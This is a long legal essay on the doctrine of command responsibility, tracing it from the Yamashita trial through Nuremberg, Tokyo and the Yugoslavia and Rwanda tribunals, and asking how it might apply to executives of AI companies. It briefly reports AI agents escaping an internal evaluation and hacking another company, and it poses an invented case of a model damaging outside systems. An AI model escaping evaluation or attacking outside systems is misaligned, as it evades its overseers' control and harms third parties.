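# Command responsibility and the executives of AI companies

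## What command responsibility is, and what it would mean to apply it to a company

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law that makes leaders answerable for crimes their subordinates commit. It applies when a leader had control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Lawyers also call it superior responsibility, since courts apply it to civilian leaders as well as military officers.

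Judges developed the modern doctrine case by case in the trials after the Second World War, starting with that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal contained no rule on the subject, according to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. States put the rule into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The statutes of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and Rwanda (1994) later included it, as did Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

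The idea of extending something like command responsibility to AI companies is much newer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now run AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as code and internet access. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) found no criminal offence that squarely fits what the agents did. But people choose to start such runs, and other people above them have the power to stop the runs, which is the kind of power that command responsibility concerns.

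But command responsibility does not currently apply to ordinary AI development. Article 28 covers only the crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, which are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Yugoslavia tribunal could try much the same crimes, except aggression. A badly secured training run is not one of these crimes, so anyone who calls for command responsibility for AI executives is either mistaken about the law or proposing something other than the current doctrine.

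### The three elements

The usual statement of what a prosecutor must prove comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal. In 2001 it gave judgment on Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, two Bosnian Croats whom prosecutors had charged partly as superiors of the people who carried out the crimes. The judgment's chapter on the law, the ICTY's *Individual Criminal Responsibility* (ICTY is the tribunal's acronym), has three elements:

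- Control: the accused and the person who committed the crime stood in a relationship of superior and subordinate.
- Knowledge: the superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had committed it.
- Failure to act: the superior did not take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the person who committed it.

Control means effective control, which the tribunal's appeal judges defined as the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct. A superior can have that ability without a title, and a title alone doesn't establish it. On the last element, a superior is required to take only the steps within their power.

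The knowledge element keeps the doctrine from being strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The Kordić judges said explicitly that a superior is not guilty merely for holding a position of authority. This matters for the comparison with companies, because modern tribunals do not punish the person at the top for whatever happens below, although people often invoke command responsibility to mean that.

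All three elements presuppose that a subordinate is guilty of a crime. In its 2016 judgment on Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, the tribunal described the superior's liability as attaching to a crime "for which his subordinate is criminally responsible", in a passage reproduced in the Case Matrix Network's collection of case law. The subordinate need not have carried out the crime himself; planning it, instigating it or helping with it is enough, according to International Criminal Law Services' *Modes of Liability*, a training manual for lawyers in Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia. The requirement of a guilty subordinate is hard to meet when a company's software did the damage.

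### Failing to act, as against ordering or helping

Leaders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes in more familiar ways. Article 7(1) of the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute covers anyone who planned, instigated, ordered, committed or aided a crime. The Kordić judges gave two examples: a superior who orders the killing of a civilian, and a political leader who plans executions and passes the instructions to a military commander. Both are liable for what they did, while Article 7(3), on superior responsibility, covers a leader's failure to act.

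Criminal law generally limits punishment for omissions. In many legal systems, a stranger who watches someone drown commits no crime, but a parent or lifeguard might, because they had a duty to act. The Kordić judges held that superior responsibility likewise arises only where the superior has a legal duty to act. They relied on reasoning from the tribunal's earlier Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, where the judges traced the doctrine to the superior's power to control subordinates. The law requires the superior to use that power against subordinates' crimes, and punishes a failure to use it diligently.

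Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make military commanders prevent breaches of the laws of war, suppress them where necessary and report them. No treaty creates an equivalent duty for the head of a research division. If an executive has a duty to know about and stop dangerous work, it has to come from domestic law or from a moral argument.

Taking part in a crime and failing to prevent it can overlap. A superior who stands by in a way that encourages the perpetrator may be liable under Article 7(1) for contributing to the crime. If the evidence proves both that a commander ordered a crime and that he failed to prevent it, then according to the training manual the court should convict him of ordering it and count his rank against him at sentencing. Superior responsibility therefore matters most when prosecutors cannot prove that the leader took part, but according to the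 manual it is often harder to prove than other forms of liability.

Lawyers have never quite settled what a superior is guilty of. The UN Secretary-General's report on the Yugoslavia statute described "imputed responsibility or criminal negligence". Imputed responsibility treats the subordinate's crime as the leader's own, while negligence is a fault of the leader. Meloni (2007) found that the tribunal's judges moved from the first view towards the second, holding superiors responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes rather than for the crimes themselves. The ICRC likewise reports that the tribunals did not treat a commander as though he had committed the crime himself, though they measured his responsibility against its gravity. The Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work on the laws of war, interprets Article 28 of the Rome Statute differently, as making superiors responsible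 for the same crimes as their subordinates rather than for a lesser offence of poor vigilance. Anyone drafting a similar rule for companies would have to choose between these approaches. A conviction for a separate offence of failing to supervise, known as a dereliction offence, carries far less stigma than a conviction for the harm itself.

### How the treaties and statutes word it

The elements of command responsibility are stable across the legal texts, but their wording varies, and some of the differences would decide cases. The table uses the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) for the Protocol, the UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (1993), and Public.Law's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* for the Rome Statute.

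| | Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87 | Yugoslavia tribunal, Article 7(3) | Rome Statute, Article 28(a): military commanders | Rome Statute, Article 28(b): civilian superiors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Art. 86: "superiors". Art. 87: commanders, for their troops and others "under their control" | "his superior", with no definition | "effective command and control, or effective authority and control" | "effective authority and control"; the crimes must also concern activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control" |
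| Knowledge | Art. 86: "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | "knew or had reason to know" | knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" | knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Failure to act | Art. 86: not taking "all feasible measures" to prevent or repress. Art. 87: a duty to prevent, suppress and report | not taking "necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish | not taking "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent, repress or refer to the authorities | as for military commanders |
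| Causal link to the crime | none stated | none stated | the crimes occur "as a result of" a failure to exercise proper control | as for military commanders |

The Protocol is the mildest of these texts. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve the superior of "penal or disciplinary responsibility", so a reprimand might be enough. The two later texts concern only criminal guilt.

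Executives are civilians, so they fall under Article 28(b), which makes them harder to convict than military commanders in two ways. First, a general is liable if he should have known about the crimes, but a civilian superior must have known about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, so inattention is not enough. Second, the crimes must fall within activities for which the civilian superior was responsible. An officer has authority over almost everything soldiers do, while an employer's authority over staff is roughly limited to their work.

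The causation question in the last row matters because, in a company, it would settle whether an executive could escape liability by showing that an accident would have happened anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Karadžić case that prosecutors need not show that the superior's failure to prevent a crime caused it. The Rome Statute's phrase "as a result of" suggests some causal requirement, and the Guide to Humanitarian Law counts causation as a fourth condition for that reason.

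### Three ways to apply it to an executive

To apply the doctrine literally, a prosecutor could charge an AI executive under Article 28(b), or under the customary rule, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. The defendant would have to be a person rather than the company, because the International Criminal Court, like the Yugoslavia tribunal before it, has jurisdiction only over natural persons. Being a civilian would not be a defence. The obstacle is that the executive's subordinates must have committed an international crime. War crimes require an armed conflict. Crimes against humanity, under the Rome Statute, require a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Aggression concerns those who direct a state's use of armed force. Commanders have wider duties under the laws of war, including disciplining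 breaches too minor to be crimes, but those must still be breaches of the laws of war. A literal case is conceivable if a company's employees operate, say, a targeting system for an army and commit war crimes in doing so, but it is hard to construct one from training and testing models.

Alternatively, a legislature could enact a domestic rule of the same form: a person with control over dangerous work, who knew or ignored the signs and did not act, is guilty of an offence. This would be new law in most places. The training manual describes superior responsibility as having no parallel among the general principles of most national systems. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in the United States is related, but for certain offences against public welfare it requires only control and failure to act, and does not require knowledge. Slabe models his proposal on the British offence of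 failing to prevent fraud. The company would be the defendant, and harmful conduct by an AI system would take the place of a subordinate's crime. Once the prosecution had proved serious harm, the company would avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions. This retains rather little of command responsibility, because it involves neither a guilty subordinate nor an individual superior.

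AI companies are subject to the law even without such a rule. Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, already imposes a general duty of reasonable care. According to Lawfare, frontier developers face a considerable risk of liability under it if they negligently cause physical harm or property damage. Criminal liability is less settled. It is uncertain, according to Just Security, how prosecutors and courts will respond when systems that plan and act by themselves cause harm.

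The remaining possibility is a moral duty. Someone may think that executives ought to find out about dangerous work under them and stop it, and that they deserve blame if they do not, without believing that any court should be involved. The Čelebići reasoning applies here too, because it holds that whoever has the power to stop subordinates from doing serious wrong has a duty to do so. An executive who can cancel a project or cut off its computing resources has that kind of power. But the settings may not be comparable. A commander sends armed people into places where atrocities are a known danger, and military law gives him the means to discipline them. Most of what a research team does endangers nobody, and an employee can resign. How much that difference matters depends on how dangerous frontier AI work is, which is a question of fact.

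One of these claims can be true while another is false. An executive may have behaved very badly and still fall outside Article 28, or have committed no offence, because criminal courts can convict only under law that existed when the person acted.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A frontier AI developer's written policy forbids training a model with internet access if the model's hacking ability exceeds a set level, called the cyber-risk limit. On day 1 an internal test shows that a model in training exceeds this limit. A research lead continues the training with internet access anyway. Her vice president receives weekly summaries that mention the test result, at least two of them before the damage occurs. The chief executive receives a monthly dashboard that omits the result. On day 20 the model damages computer systems outside the company.

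Nobody above the research lead ordered this. If the vice president had told her to leave the connection open, a prosecutor would look first at that instruction, and superior responsibility would add little. Since neither executive gave such an order, any case against either of them rests on inaction.

Read literally, the doctrine does not apply, because damage to outside computers in peacetime is not an international crime. A domestic rule of the same form would first run into difficulty with the research lead, because she broke a company policy, which is not in itself an offence, and the model that did the damage is not a legal person. A statute that required a guilty subordinate might therefore fail here unless prosecutors could find some offence that she had committed. This problem would not arise if the statute based liability on the harm. The moral question does not depend on either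 kind of statute and can begin with what each executive could have stopped. By that measure, the vice president, who had the flag in their inbox, looks worse than the chief executive, unless the chief executive had accepted a dashboard that could so easily omit a warning like this.

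## The Yamashita trial and the postwar cases

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before the American invasion (Landrum, *The Yamashita War Crimes Trial*). The fullest account of what followed is *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, an Allied body. His lawyers said that he at first commanded only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon, the main island. Air, transport and naval units came under his command piecemeal over the following months. He left Manila for the mountains in late December and ordered the city's evacuation, but naval troops stayed. In two weeks of February 1945, Japanese forces in Manila killed more than 8,000 unarmed civilians.

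The American army charged Yamashita about three weeks after he surrendered. The charge was that he had failed "to control the operations of the members of his command, permitting them to commit" atrocities. In the charge, prosecutors did not allege that he had ordered the crimes, taken part in them or known about them. When the defence asked for details, the prosecution filed a bill of particulars, a list of the specific acts behind a charge, with 64 items. Prosecutors added 59 more on 29 October 1945, the day the trial proper began. The first item alleged the killing and mistreatment of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. The items described what his troops had done without specifying his own acts or omissions.

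### The evidence and the verdict

A military commission of five army officers, none of them a lawyer, heard 286 witnesses in Manila. The defence hardly disputed that the atrocities had happened, so the verdict depended on what Yamashita knew and what he could have done.

The prosecutor mainly argued that the crimes were so widespread and notorious that Yamashita must have known of them if he was making any effort to do his job, and that if he did not know, it was because he "took affirmative action not to know". The prosecution also had some direct evidence, of mixed quality. A former secretary to a pro-Japanese Filipino general testified that the general had told him of an order from Yamashita to wipe out the population. Another witness claimed to have heard Yamashita refuse to withdraw such an order while the general's grandson interpreted, but the grandson denied interpreting any such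 conversation. The testimony of Yamashita's own chief legal officer was more damaging. He said he had told Yamashita that there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas, and had proposed leaving their punishment to officers working with the military police. He said Yamashita nodded, and about 600 people were executed without a proper trial. Yamashita denied that the conversation took place.

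Yamashita testified that he had ordered no atrocities and received no reports of any. He said American attacks had cut his communications, and he was fighting with scattered units and subordinates he did not know. He also said he could order the naval troops in Manila to advance or retreat but had no power to discipline them. An army lawyer who reviewed the trial record that December doubted some of this. One of Yamashita's generals had admitted being in contact with the troops in Manila until 20 February and with Yamashita until June. Yamashita had also never inspected a prisoner-of-war camp, although guards mistreated prisoners within a few hundred yards of his headquarters.

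By the end of the trial, the prosecution was also arguing that even if Yamashita had not known about the crimes, he had a duty to know, and his ignorance was criminal negligence. According to United Nations War Crimes Commission records, the prosecutor supported this with an analogy to ordinary domestic law, under which anyone who controls "a dangerous instrumentality" and fails to take proper care is responsible for the consequences. Proposals to hold AI executives liable on the model of command responsibility therefore draw on a doctrine whose first modern prosecution used an analogy to the law on dangerous instrumentalities.

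The officers convicted Yamashita on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to death. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* reproduces their findings. The officers said that a commander does not become a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but that he may be criminally liable, depending on the circumstances, if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to "discover and control" them. They found that Japanese troops had committed a series of atrocities, which their officers had in many cases supervised, and that Yamashita had "failed to provide effective control" of his troops "as was required by the circumstances".

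Yamashita's lawyers asked the reviewing generals for clemency, arguing that the second conclusion described no criminal intent and at worst ordinary negligence, for which hanging was grossly disproportionate. The generals refused, and the army hanged him on 23 February 1946.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Before the execution, Yamashita's lawyers had petitioned the US Supreme Court for habeas corpus, a remedy that tests whether the authorities are holding someone lawfully. This limited what the Court would consider, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote in the majority opinion of 4 February 1946 (available on Justia) that the Court was not concerned with Yamashita's guilt or innocence. The Court held that the commission had authority to try him and that the charge described a violation of the laws of war.

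Stone found the commander's duty in several treaties. The 1907 Hague rules required a lawful army to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates", and required the commander of an occupying force to do all in his power to maintain public order. Stone also argued that the law's purpose of protecting civilians and prisoners would largely be defeated if the commander of an invading army could go unpunished for neglecting to protect them. He concluded that a commander had to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". In a footnote, he cited a 1901 American military ruling that an officer was not guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had the power to prevent it.

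The majority declined to consider what steps Yamashita had taken or whether they were enough, and left those questions to the officers who tried him. It also expressed no view on whether admitting hearsay and opinion evidence had been wise. Courts and commentators are right to cite the case for the existence of a duty, but the Court itself did not find that Yamashita had breached it.

Stone did not say in the opinion whether "permitting" a crime requires knowing about it. However, he wrote in another footnote that the commission could properly convict on the facts it had found, and it had not found that Yamashita knew of the crimes.

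### The dissents

Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy thought the charge described no recognised crime. He pointed out that it did not even allege that Yamashita knew of his troops' crimes, and that American forces had spent months destroying the communications and organisation he would have needed to control his men. He paraphrased the charge as "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops" and said the victors were judging Yamashita by disorder that they had largely created. Murphy also wrote that the treaties Stone cited did not deal with an army under constant attack, and that "responsible for his subordinates" might only mean that a commander answers to his own superiors.

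Murphy accepted that commanders could be guilty through inaction, as in older cases where officers knew that a crime was coming, had the power to stop it and did nothing. According to United Nations War Crimes Commission extracts from his opinion, he wrote that "some element of knowledge or direct connection with the atrocities" would have made the problem entirely different. He objected that the charge against Yamashita let the military commission invent whatever standard of duty it liked after the event.

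Wiley Rutledge agreed with Murphy about the crime but wrote mainly about the trial. The commission had accepted affidavits, diaries, newspapers, hearsay several times removed and a propaganda film. The defence had received 59 new allegations on the day testimony began and was given no extra time to prepare for them. Rutledge also objected to what he called mass guilt. He wrote that under American tradition, individuals were not guilty of others' wrongs unless they had actively taken part, or had knowingly failed to act when they had the duty and the power to do so.

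The majority never really answered Murphy's point about battle conditions, because it had declined to weigh the evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross still asks students, in its teaching case *United States, In re Yamashita*, whether the victors can fairly assess intense combat in retrospect.

### What was Yamashita guilty of?

People have argued about the verdict ever since. A. Frank Reel, one of the defence lawyers, wrote a book about the case, and in November 1949 Brigadier General Courtney Whitney wrote a memorandum, *The Case of General Yamashita*, to rebut the book. Critics of the verdict often say that the commission applied strict liability, so Yamashita was executed because of his rank. Defenders say that the commission inferred his knowledge from the scale of the crimes.

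Strict liability does not fit what the officers wrote. They said that a commander was not automatically liable, and they listed the tactical situation and the quality of his staff and troops as important factors, which would be irrelevant if rank alone made him liable. Critics can still point out that the officers made no finding that Yamashita knew of the crimes, and that the Supreme Court upheld the charge anyway.

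The officers on the commission could certainly have inferred that Yamashita knew of the crimes. Crimes committed across a whole archipelago over many months, often under the supervision of Japanese officers, are hard to miss, and the legal officer's testimony, if true, linked Yamashita directly to some of the killings. But the commission never said that it had drawn this inference. It summarised the prosecution's claim that Yamashita must have permitted or secretly ordered the crimes, and his denial, without choosing between them.

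A third reading, which fits the words better, is that Yamashita was guilty of making no effective attempt to find out and intervene. Any ignorance on his part would then be part of the offence. The editors of the United Nations War Crimes Commission report came close to this view. They thought such widespread crimes could be treated either as initial evidence that he knew or as evidence that he had failed in a duty to discover how his troops were behaving. They also suggested that the law might have expected less of a younger or less experienced officer, which would make sense only if the standard was negligence rather than strict liability.

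The judgment still has a serious flaw. The officers acknowledged that Yamashita had faced great difficulties, but they did not say which inspection he should have made or which order he should have given, so nobody can tell whether they punished him for a real failure or simply for a bad outcome. A statute that punished executives for failing to exercise "effective control as required by the circumstances" would have the same problem.

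### Later cases on knowledge

Courts soon had to decide how much a commander needed to know. Several followed Yamashita's case closely. In April 1946, an American commission sentenced Shiyoku Kou to death for permitting crimes against prisoners. Kou had run the prison camps under Yamashita and testified for him. But many of the trials that the War Crimes Commission's editors compared seemed to assume some knowledge on the commander's part. So did the new French and Dutch laws they collected. France punished superiors who had "organised or tolerated" crimes, and the Netherlands punished those who deliberately permitted them. But China's law covered any superior who had not fulfilled a duty to prevent crimes, and it did not mention knowledge.

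American judges at Nuremberg dealt with the intermediate case of a leader who knows something but does not inquire further. Karl Brandt held high authority over German medical services, and in May 1943 he attended a meeting where doctors reported that they had infected concentration camp prisoners to test drugs and that three had died. Brandt neither objected nor investigated. The judges found that his position gave him a duty to inquire, and that even the slightest inquiry would have shown him that the subjects had not consented. Another panel had acquitted Field Marshal Erhard Milch over experiments connected with the air force, because it was not satisfied that he knew they were dangerous or involved unwilling subjects. It did not consider whether he should have asked. The two judgments are perhaps consistent, since Brandt had heard a report of deaths. Both cases concern the supervision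 of research, which makes them more similar to the work of an AI laboratory than most of the military cases are.

The Hostages case, decided in February 1948, concerned German generals whose troops had killed and deported civilians in south-eastern Europe and Norway. Several generals said that reports had never reached them or that they had been away. The judges replied that a commander "will not ordinarily be permitted to deny knowledge of reports received at his headquarters", because staff sent the reports there for his benefit. A commander's absence did not excuse crimes that followed from his own orders or policies. He would not ordinarily be responsible for unexpected events while he was away unless he approved of them when he learned of them.

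This presumption concerns information that has already arrived, and the judges based it on the German army's use of telephones, radio, couriers and daily reports. They allowed that a commander might occasionally lose touch through unexpected events. Yamashita could therefore still have used his defence of broken communications, provided the judges believed it. The vice president in the previous section's invented case would have a much weaker defence, because her company's systems were working and the weekly summaries were addressed to her.

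Later in 1948 another Nuremberg panel decided the High Command case, against senior German officers who had mostly served on the Russian front. Prosecutors cited Yamashita to argue that a commander in occupied territory was responsible for crimes there simply because of his position. The judges rejected this, saying that modern war requires delegation and that a high commander may assume responsible subordinates will carry out the details lawfully. He was guilty only if there was "a personal dereliction," meaning that either the act was directly traceable to him or his failure to supervise was criminally negligent. The negligence had to show "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates" that amounted to acquiescence.

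The judges acquitted Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb over the mistreatment of prisoners of war in his area, because others controlled the camps and the evidence did not show that he knew. They convicted him of passing on an order that he knew would expose Soviet civilians to unlawful killing, or at least of putting it into effect without correcting its illegal parts. They also convicted his successor, Georg von Küchler, whose headquarters had received reports that his units were executing captured Soviet political officers. When he denied having seen the reports, the judges answered that "it was his business to know".

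The High Command judges also distinguished Yamashita's case. They said that his authority had apparently been unrestricted and that his own troops had committed the crimes, whereas in the German cases higher authorities had often been behind them. This somewhat overstates Yamashita's authority, since he had limited power over the naval troops in Manila. But the distinction let the judges treat the Supreme Court with respect while refusing to read its decision as strict liability.

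In September 1949, a tribunal in Tokyo acquitted Admiral Soemu Toyoda, a former commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. The tribunal said that a commander was guilty if he knew of atrocities, or "should by the exercise of ordinary diligence have learned" of them, and let them continue. On paper, this standard was stricter than the one in the High Command case, because a lack of ordinary diligence is much easier to prove than wanton disregard. The acquittal shows that a negligence standard does not make conviction of the person at the top automatic.

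An American court-martial later applied a narrower standard. In March 1968 soldiers from Captain Ernest Medina's company killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. At Medina's trial in 1971, the judge told the jury that a commander was responsible if he actually knew that his troops were committing or about to commit a war crime and wrongfully failed to act. Being at the scene without that knowledge was not enough, and the jury could not infer knowledge merely from his position as commander. The jury acquitted him. The instruction was narrower than the army's 1956 field manual, which also covered commanders who should have known. But Medina was on trial for manslaughter and other offences under American military law, so the instruction did not settle what international law required.

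### Civilians

The Tokyo tribunal, where judges from eleven countries tried Japan's wartime leaders, extended the duty to control beyond the army. Kōki Hirota was foreign minister when Japanese troops took Nanjing in December 1937 and began killing and raping its inhabitants. Reports of the atrocities reached him almost immediately. He raised the reports with the War Ministry, which assured him that the atrocities would stop, but they continued for weeks. In 1948 the majority held that he should have demanded immediate action from the cabinet, and that relying on assurances he knew to be worthless was criminal negligence. It also convicted him over Japan's wars of aggression and sentenced him to death.

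Hirota's knowledge was clear enough, but as foreign minister he did not command soldiers. He could complain, press his colleagues or resign, which might have brought down the government, but he could not discipline anyone in Nanjing. The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, would have acquitted him, and his dissent warned against holding civilian officials responsible for how an army behaves in the field. If influence like Hirota's is enough for liability, the doctrine could extend to many executives who can influence a project but cannot stop it. Röling's objection seems strong here because Hirota did not control the troops. It would be weaker for a civilian minister who did.

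Prosecutors at Nuremberg made a similar argument against company directors. In the trial of managers from the chemical company IG Farben, they relied on the Brandt judgment to argue that members of the managing board either knew what the company was doing at Auschwitz and elsewhere or had a duty to find out. The judges refused to convict anyone merely for belonging to the board. They convicted some of the directors, but only on evidence of each man's own conduct.

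By the time of Medina's trial, commanders clearly had a duty to control their troops and could be guilty without having given criminal orders. Courts had also generally accepted that the duty was limited by what the commander had the power to do. They had not agreed on what he had to know, and "actual knowledge", "ordinary diligence" and "wanton disregard" can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Later treaties and tribunals adopted more definite wording on knowledge, but the wording varied. Hirota's conviction established that civilians were not exempt, but left unclear how much control over the perpetrators a civilian needed to have.

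## Effective control and who counts as a superior

The majority of the Tokyo tribunal convicted Kōki Hirota although he had no power to discipline the soldiers in Nanjing. Half a century later, in the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal required effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Other international courts have mostly followed this stricter test.

The case concerned a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. Prosecutors charged three men as superiors of the guards, and in 1998 the trial judges convicted only one of them on that basis. Zdravko Mucić argued that he had never formally been the camp's commander, but the judges convicted him because he ran the camp in practice and could discipline the guards. His deputy, Hazim Delić, gave the guards orders and frightened them, but the evidence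 did not show that he could prevent or punish what they did. The judges acquitted him as a superior and convicted him only of crimes he had committed himself. Zejnil Delalić, a businessman before the war, coordinated the area's military and civilian authorities and signed papers about prisoners. The judges acquitted him of all charges because he had no command over the camp.

Prosecutors appealed against Delalić's acquittal, arguing that a person with substantial influence over the perpetrators should count as a superior. The appeal judges rejected this in 2001 because they found too little support for it in earlier judgments and state practice. The rule is also justified in principle, because the doctrine punishes a failure to use a power, so there has to be a power that would probably have worked. Guards can refuse a request to stop from someone who only has influence over them.

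The power need not come from law. A judgment published by the Judiciary of Rwanda gives the example of self-proclaimed governments, where soldiers obey officials who were not validly appointed. The Čelebići appeal judges let courts presume that someone with formal authority has effective control unless the evidence points the other way, but prosecutors still have to prove control beyond reasonable doubt.

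Later appeal judgments added two limits that matter for companies. First, the accused must be able to prevent and punish crimes and must also stand above the perpetrator in some hierarchy, even an informal one. In the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović, the judges noted that a police officer can prevent and punish crimes throughout a district without being the superior of every criminal in it. Second, the judges in the Hadžihasanović case held in 2003, by three votes to two, that a commander is not liable for crimes his troops committed before he took over. On that view, a newly hired executive would not be liable as a superior for last year's training run. The two dissenting judges thought that a new commander who learned of earlier crimes should have to punish them.

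### What courts accept as evidence of control

Judges treat effective control as a question of evidence and look at how the organisation worked from day to day. No single fact proves it. The fullest list of relevant facts comes from the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018 on other points. Several items on the list, such as the power to send troops into battle, have no counterpart in an office, but others can be applied to one fairly easily.

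| What courts look for | What it might look like in an AI company |
|---|---|
| Power to give orders | Authority to start, change or stop a training run |
| Whether people obey | Records of runs that staff stopped, or didn't stop, when told to |
| Power to discipline | Suspending system access, formal warnings, cutting bonuses |
| Power to appoint and remove | Hiring, reassigning and dismissing research staff |
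| Receiving reports | A place on the distribution list for test results and incident reports |
| Control of money and equipment | Allocating computing resources and budgets |

The second row is the easiest to forget when reading an organisation chart. Dario Kordić, the Bosnian Croat politician from the judgment on the three elements, had great influence in central Bosnia and issued orders to soldiers, but the trial judges did not convict him as a superior. He was a civilian outside the military chain of command, and they were not satisfied that he could prevent or punish the soldiers' crimes. They convicted him instead for his own part in planning and instigating crimes.

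Tribunals have differed on how closely a civilian's control must resemble a military commander's. According to extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, the Čelebići trial judges required a degree of control "similar to that of military commanders". Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every employer, because employers cannot lock up disobedient workers. In 2002, appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal held in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a mayor, that a civilian needs a similar degree of control but may exercise it in a different way. A trial chamber at the Yugoslavia tribunal had gone further in 1999, in the case of Zlatko Aleksovski, who ran a prison. It said that a civilian who could not punish anyone might still be a superior if his position required him to report crimes and his reports were likely to lead to an investigation. This is a low standard, although the judges also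 required the civilian to rank above the perpetrator. Without that requirement, an employee with access to a whistleblowing hotline would come close to qualifying.

### A tea factory, a radio station and a coal company

Alfred Musema, the director of the Gisovu Tea Factory in western Rwanda, led attacks in 1994 on Tutsi who had fled to the surrounding hills. The ICTR, the UN tribunal for Rwanda, found in January 2000 that factory employees were among the attackers and that Musema had power over them in law and in fact. The judges pointed to his power to hire and dismiss. He could have dismissed employees who took part, or threatened to, and he could have tried to stop the use of factory vehicles and uniforms in the attacks.

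Prosecutors argued that Musema was also the superior of villagers who grew tea for the factory and of other people in the region. The judges accepted that the local population saw him as a powerful man, but held that this did not prove he controlled them. *Musema* is therefore authority for treating a company director as the superior of his own employees, but not of other people merely because they see him as powerful.

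Some scholars think that even this went too far. *Command Responsibility of Civilian Superiors for Genocide* (2004) argues that the tribunal applied the wrong standard to Musema, because the doctrine works properly only where a civilian's control strongly resembles military command. Schmidt (2015), in *Crimes of Business in International Law*, also treats as an open question whether "legal and financial control" of a workforce amounts to effective control. The criticism has some force. A man who has joined a genocide with the government's backing may not care much about his job at a tea factory, so it is hard to say the threat of dismissal would have stopped him. The criticism is weaker against the finding on vehicles, because the attackers needed them and the factory owned them.

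A worker whom Musema dismissed from the tea factory could go on killing, but a researcher who loses access to an AI company's computers usually cannot go on training the model. An executive's power to cut off that access is therefore much closer to a power to prevent than Musema's power to dismiss was.

The tribunal convicted Musema of genocide based on his presence and participation in the attacks as well as his position, so his case does not show how a court would treat a director who stayed in his office. Appeal judges later quashed a conviction for rape but upheld his other convictions and his life sentence.

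Ferdinand Nahimana's case comes closer. He was a historian who helped found RTLM, a private radio station whose broadcasters urged listeners to kill Tutsi in 1994. He did not manage it from day to day. The trial judges convicted him in 2003 both for his own acts and as a superior. In November 2007 the appeal judges reversed all the convictions for his own acts. They upheld two convictions as a superior of RTLM's staff, for direct and public incitement to genocide and for persecution, both over broadcasts after 6 April 1994. They cut his sentence from life to 30 years.

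Most of the evidence of Nahimana's control concerned what happened when he intervened. Before the genocide, he had represented the station when the information minister complained about its programmes. In the summer of 1994, French officials objected to broadcasts attacking the commander of the UN force in Rwanda. Nahimana told them he would get the journalists to stop, and those attacks stopped. The judges inferred that he could also have stopped the calls to kill Tutsi.

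This reasoning matters for founders and large shareholders who have no formal role in research. One successful intervention is good evidence that they have the power to intervene, even if they are outside the chain of command. Founders would not necessarily benefit from never interfering, because a court can also infer control from other facts, and a founder who steps in when something is dangerous has at least used his power as the doctrine requires.

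Some international lawyers say that an international tribunal has only once convicted a civilian in a purely civilian setting solely as a superior. Nahimana fits that description, but only because the appeal judges in 2007 overturned the convictions that rested on any other basis. Musema does not, since the tribunal also convicted him for his own part in the attacks. If the count is right, the only clear example in the modern case law on civilian workplaces comes from a radio station whose broadcasts were themselves the crime.

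The leading American case on company executives is *Doe v. Drummond*, a civil lawsuit that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2015. Relatives of people killed by the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group, claimed that the Alabama coal company Drummond had paid the group to protect its mine and railway. Drummond denied it. The relatives sued executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which the Supreme Court had read as allowing suits only against individuals, not companies.

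The appeals court accepted that plaintiffs can use command responsibility under that statute, and did not throw out the claim merely because the defendants were businessmen. It ruled for the executives because the relatives had not produced enough evidence that the executives had effective control over the paramilitaries. Paying an armed group may make someone an accomplice, if he has the necessary knowledge or purpose, but it does not make him the group's commander. The claims against the company itself failed because the relevant conduct had too little connection with the United States.

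### Crimes within the superior's area of work

Under Article 28(b)(ii) of the Rome Statute, a civilian superior is responsible only for crimes that concern activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control". The Rwanda tribunal's statute had no such requirement.

Nahimana would have had no defence under this clause, because broadcasting was RTLM's business. Musema might have had one, because the Rwanda judges described his legal authority as covering employees when they were on factory premises or doing factory work elsewhere, and employees who hunted people in the hills were doing neither. A prosecutor would have had to rely on their use of factory vehicles and uniforms.

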